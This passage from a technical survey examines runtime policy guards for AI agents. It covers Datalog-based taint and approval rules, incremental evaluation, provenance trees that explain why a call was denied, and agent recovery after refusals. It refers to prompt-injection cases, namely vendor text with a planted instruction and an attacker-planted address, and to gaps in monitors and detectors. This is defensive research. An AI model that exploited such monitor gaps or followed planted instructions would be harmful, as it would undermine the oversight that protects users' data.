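| No outside email from a context that is both tainted and secret | Two marks for each event or file that a later event may depend on |
| Return a folder to some state that an earlier listing recorded | Every distinct listing |

Hourly subtotals would reduce the memory needed for the spending cap to 25 numbers. Each transfer might then count for up to an hour too long, so the error could only cause unnecessary refusals.

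In temporal Datalog, where facts carry times, the window validity problem is to decide whether an engine can drop all facts older than a given age without ever changing a later answer. The window is often easy to find when rules are non-recursive and have time limits. Suppose an email needs an approval from the last 24 hours, and an approval counts only if a balance lookup preceded it by at most an hour. The engine can then drop raw facts older than 25 hours. If it stores the valid approvals as derived facts, it can drop each lookup after one hour.

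The taint rules have no such window on raw events, because taint can pass through any number of steps. The vendor's text at event 3 may still matter at event 8,000, but the engine can discard the text and the old edges if it keeps the taint marks.

Monitors for temporal logic discard old data in a similar way. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) gives the example of a system that must notify a user within 30 days of processing data. The monitor for the `since` condition stores only the latest time it has read and the time of the earliest processing event with no notification after it. When a notification arrives, the monitor clears the second time.

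A monitor that discards old events may be unable to switch policies during a run. Shortening a deadline from 30 days to 15 always works, because the monitor already has to track the elapsed time up to the old limit. Replacing a policy that allows everything with a real restriction may fail, because a monitor for the old policy need not have stored anything. Hublet and colleagues prove that, for any two policies in past-time metric logic without data values, an algorithm can decide whether the change is always possible. This decision problem is PSPACE-complete without time limits and far harder with them. A monitor that keeps the full log on disk can still switch by replaying the log under the new policy.

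### Which agent monitors are incremental

The early version of FORGE used incremental evaluation. In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy language for live checks must support efficient incremental evaluation, or the guard could be used to stall the agent. They implemented the rules in Differential Datalog, and the related product's documentation, Policy Compiler's *Introduction*, advertised the same engine.

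The current FORGE runs on Soufflé. SASY's later documentation, *Translate a Policy*, also describes a service that turns a written policy into Soufflé rules and C++ functions for checking content. Soufflé evaluates a program once from start to finish, a design that Yu and colleagues call one-shot only. In their paper on the current FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues leave incremental evaluation to future work and say its drawback is extra overhead. That overhead may be why they changed engines.

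FORGE updates its facts incrementally, because each worker receives only the changes to the event graph, but it reruns the rules for every decision. This was fast enough on the eight airline tasks the team timed. A separate load test replayed 998 recorded requests against a fixed graph, so it does not show how decisions slow down as a run grows.

Some other guards are incremental by design. Sapien advances an automaton with its stored values, and ContrAgent updates counters. Amazon's reference interpreter for Dogwood, by contrast, can slow down as its log grows.

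A guard can get most of the benefit without an incremental engine. If every deny rule starts from the candidate action, non-recursive rules work like the delta rule, and only recursive relations such as `tainted` need a full recomputation. To avoid this, the code that logs an event could compute the event's marks from those of its direct predecessors and store them as ordinary facts.

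## Explaining why a rule fired

A taint mark stored as an ordinary fact records that event 8 is tainted, but not how it became tainted. To find out, a reviewer needs the derivation, which is the tree of facts and rule steps that leads from the recorded events to the conclusion. Database papers call this query provenance.

Each node in the tree is a fact, and its children are the facts that one rule combined to derive it. The leaves come straight from the database. This is the derivation of `leak(5, 8)`, the violation caused by the email to Pat:

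```
leak(5, 8)
|-- sensitive_read(5)
|   |-- output(5, 4, "salary table")
|   |-- call(4, read_file, "salaries.csv")
|   `-- sensitive("salaries.csv")
|-- outside_send(8, "pat@outside.example")
|   |-- call(8, send_email, "pat@outside.example")
|   `-- not staff("pat@outside.example")
`-- 5 < 8
```

Two of the leaves, `5 < 8` and `not staff(...)`, aren't rows in the database.

### Which facts sufficed, and how

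In *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, Calautti, Livshits and colleagues (2023) call the set of facts at the leaves of a tree its support. The why-provenance of an answer is the collection of the supports of all its trees, so each support is enough to derive the answer. `leak(5, 8)` has one support, the four rows at the leaves. The definition covers only rules without negation, so an explanation has to note the missing `staff` row separately.

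Other answers have several derivations. In the delegation example, the sub-agent `checker` may read vendor.txt through Ann's own grant and also through the chain that runs from Ann to the assistant to `reader`. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, give every input fact a tag and calculate with the tags. They multiply the tags of facts that a rule joins and add the results of alternative derivations. Let m stand for Ann's own permission, p for her grant to `checker`, and q, r and s for the three grants in the longer chain:

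```
may_read(checker) = m·p + m·q·r·s
```

This is how-provenance. The tags can take values from any commutative semiring, a set with an addition and a multiplication that follow the usual laws of arithmetic but need not allow subtraction. One expression can therefore answer several questions:

| Question | Values of the tags | "Add" means | "Multiply" means | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many derivations are there? | All 1 | Add | Multiply | 2 |
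| Does `checker` keep access if Ann withdraws her grant to the assistant? | q false, the rest true | Or | And | Yes |
| When does access end, if p expires at 10:00, q at 12:00, and r and s at 11:00? | The expiry times, with m never expiring | Take the later time | Take the earlier time | 11:00 |

The last answer might surprise Ann, whose own grant to `checker` ends an hour earlier.

Green and colleagues use "why-provenance" for something coarser, a single set of all the facts that contributed to an answer, and they show that it loses information. Take a rule that is supposed to require two approvers:

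```
enough(D) :- approved(D, V), approved(D, W).
```

If Ann's approval has tag a and Ben's has tag b, the single set is {a, b}, which makes it look as though both approvals were needed. The expression is a² + 2ab + b², and its first term shows that Ann's approval alone satisfied both conditions because the rule is missing `V != W`.

### Too many derivations

Suppose `reader` signs a grant back to the assistant, with tag t. The assistant's permission now has infinitely many derivations, since each trip around the circle makes a new tree:

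```
may_read(assistant) = m·q + m·q·r·t + m·q·r²·t² + ...
```

Green and colleagues extend their method to such cases with formal power series, sums that may have infinitely many terms. In *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022), a series is a table that assigns a coefficient to every product of tags.

An event graph has no cycles, so its derivations are finite, but there can still be far too many to list. In the office assistant's run, each call depends on the whole conversation before it and each output depends on its call, so taint can travel from the vendor's text at event 3 to the email at event 8 along nine paths. Each further call and its output triple the number of paths, so the taint mark on a call made twenty calls later would have about 31 billion derivations.

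A reviewer usually needs only one proof tree for a fact, preferably a small one. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (Zhao, Subotić and Scholz, 2019) describes how the authors built this into Soufflé. For each fact, Soufflé stores the number of the rule that derived it and the height of its shortest proof tree. Input facts have height 0, and a derived fact's height is one more than the greatest height among the facts its rule used. If the engine later finds a shorter derivation, it lowers the stored height.

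Soufflé builds a proof tree only when a user asks for one. To explain `tainted(8)`, which has height 2, it searches for facts that match the recorded rule and have heights below 2. It finds `edge(3, 8)` and `tainted(3)`, and the user can then expand `tainted(3)` in the same way. On Java analyses with tens of millions of derived facts, recording each fact's rule and height raised running time by 27% and memory use by 45% on average. Even the smallest trees in those analyses can be more than 200 levels high, so users open a few levels at a time.

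One small tree may not show everything that needs to be repaired. The smallest tree for `checker` contains only Ann's direct grant. If she withdraws that grant, `checker` still has access through the longer chain.

Finding every explanation is much harder than finding one. Calautti and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a given set of facts is exactly the support of some derivation when the rules are fixed. The problem is NP-complete for Datalog, even with linear rules, but takes only a constant number of parallel steps for non-recursive rules. These are worst cases over all sets of rules, but the check is easy for the taint rules on an event graph because each derivation is a single path.

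Calautti and colleagues list explanations by translating the problem into a logical formula for a SAT solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. They consider only proof trees in which a fact has the same derivation wherever it occurs. After each solution, they add a condition that excludes it and run the solver again, so an auditor can request explanations one at a time.

### Why an action was not allowed

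The derivation of `unapproved(8, "pat@outside.example")` shows only that Pat is a recipient of event 8 and that `cleared` has no matching row. The agent's user will want to know why that row is missing, but the derivation doesn't include the reason, because a fact that no rule derived has no derivation tree.

What does exist is a collection of failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues let the user build one of them step by step, choosing a rule and then values for its variables, while Soufflé marks the conditions that hold and those that fail. For the missing `cleared` row, the natural choice is the approval at position 7:

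| Fact to explain | Condition | Holds? |
|---|---|---|
| `cleared(8, "pat@outside.example")` | `recipient(8, "pat@outside.example")` | Yes |
| | `approval("pat@outside.example", 7)` | No |
| | `7 < 8` | Yes |
| `approval("pat@outside.example", 7)` | `output(7, 6, "approved")` | Yes |
| | `call(6, request_approval, "pat@outside.example")` | No |

The request at position 6 named Dana. If it had named Pat, the email would have passed.

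The user has to make the choices because the number of failed trees can be infinite and the engine has no way to know which one contains the real mistake. An approval for Pat at any earlier position would also have cleared the email. A policy author who can guess the likely mistake can write a rule for it in advance:

```
near_miss(S, A, B, P) :- unapproved(S, A), approval(B, P), P < S.
```

This returns `near_miss(8, "pat@outside.example", "dana@corp.example", 7)`, which a guard can turn into the message "The approval at position 7 is for Dana, but this email goes to Pat."

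Sometimes the agent cannot or should not supply the missing fact. Adding Pat to the staff list would stop `leak` from firing, but the entry would be false. An approval for Pat at position 10 would come too late for event 8, so the guard's message should prompt the agent to get the approval and then propose the email again.

### What guards return

Published guards give the agent or its developer quite different amounts of explanation:

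| System | What comes back after a violation |
|---|---|
| Invariant | An error with the rule's message |
| FORGE | A denial trace or a message with the blocked call, the reason and a suggestion |
| SASY, FORGE's demonstration site | A message and suggestion that the policy author attached to the rule |
| VIGIL | The offending call, found by the solver |

In Invariant Labs' example, the result is "Don't use send_email after get_website". This identifies the rule, but if the agent had visited ten pages, the developer would still have to find the one that triggered it. The engine had to find that page to apply the rule, so including it in the error would take little extra work.

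FORGE's algorithm builds its denial trace from the facts the policy derived. Palumbo and colleagues print shorter messages. When the coding agent tries to publish unscanned code, the message reports that some edits lack a scan and names the tool to call. The toxic-flow message instead tells the agent not to email outsiders, because the agent cannot remove the taint.

In SASY's airline policy, the author writes these texts as comments above each rule, tagged `@deny_message` and `@suggestion`, and nothing ensures that they match the rule. For example, one rule blocks cancelling a reservation if a lookup returned "no" for insurance and no lookup returned "gold" for membership, and its suggestion is to consider adding travel insurance. If a customer adds it and the agent looks up the reservation again, the old "no" is still in the trace, so the same rule blocks the cancellation again unless SASY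 matches only the latest lookup.

*VIGIL* gets its explanation from the SMT solver. When the trace and a policy statement contradict each other, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that conflict on their own. In the car-camera example, the core leads to the step that used an unvalidated motion estimate.

### Whether agents recover

Agents often finish a task after a refusal. In FORGE's customer-service tests, the guard refused at least one call in 68 airline trials, and 52 of those still succeeded. In retail it was 108 of 131. The largest group of refusals, 85 calls, involved a missing check or confirmation, which the agent could usually go back and get. On AgentDojo, recovery was much rarer:

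| Policy, with the user's request repeated | Successful runs among those with a refusal, no attack | The same, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | 36 of 151 (24%) | 525 of 1,575 (33%) |
| Information flow | 10 of 287 (3%) | 172 of 2,745 (6%) |

Refusals under the information-flow policy leave the agent with little to try, because the untrusted text stays in its context.

None of these results isolates the effect of the explanation, because every refusal in FORGE's tests came with one. Sometimes the refusal alone may have been enough. The airline refusals included 42 attempted cancellations that the rules did not allow, and if the right outcome was to leave the booking alone, blocking the call produced it. Palumbo and colleagues also told the simulated customers, in both conditions, to wait for the result of an operation before ending the conversation, which real customers may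 be less willing to do.

The LEANGUARD test described earlier compared refusals with and without explanations. Agents completed slightly more tasks when refusals included explanations, but each explanation combined the broken rule with a hint.

An explanation can also replace information that the agent should no longer have. In FORGE's test where a manager asked about a user's availability, the assistant's first reply mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner. The refusal included an instruction to give only days and times. For the second attempt, the model received the rejected reply and the refusal but not the private messages the details came from, so it could delete details but had no source for new ones.

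### Proofs from temporal-logic monitors

Monitors for MFOTL usually report only the data values that satisfy or violate a formula. In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel add a proof tree to each verdict. Their paper *WHYMON* presents the tool, which has a graphical interface for exploring the trees.

WhyMon gives a proof when a formula fails as well as when it holds. For Pat's address, a proof that `once approval(a)` fails at event 8 must show that no event up to that point approves Pat. Such a proof is longer than a derivation of `leak(5, 8)`, but nobody has to guess which failed attempt to look at.

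The trees also serve as certificates. WhyMon has no correctness proof, but *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* describes a separate program, verified in Isabelle, that checks its output. A similar checker for Datalog derivations would be short, since it only has to confirm that each node follows from its children by one of the rules. It would catch an engine that reports a false violation, but not one that loses a `deny` row, because then there is no tree to check. WhyMon's method also produces a proof for a verdict of "no violation".

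### What a derivation leaves unexplained

A derivation shows that a verdict follows from the rules and the recorded facts, either of which may be wrong. When a rule fires by mistake, the derivation tree often makes the mistake obvious. The personal-data rule reported `exposed(3, 8)`, and its tree ends in the email address that the attacker had planted in the vendor's text. A reviewer can see that this is not the kind of personal data the rule should protect. When a rule fails to fire when it should, as happens with Invariant's address pattern for mail.com, its author gets no tree and has no reason to ask for one.

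The tree also doesn't explain the agent's behaviour. The edge from event 3 to event 8 doesn't show whether the model was following the planted instruction.

Detectors limit explanations further. In the tree for `exposed(3, 8)`, the `pii` result is a leaf, even though a classifier may have used every word of the text to produce it. If the guard stores the text, the detector's version and its result, a reviewer can at least read the input and rerun the detector, though a detector that uses a language model may return a different result the second time.
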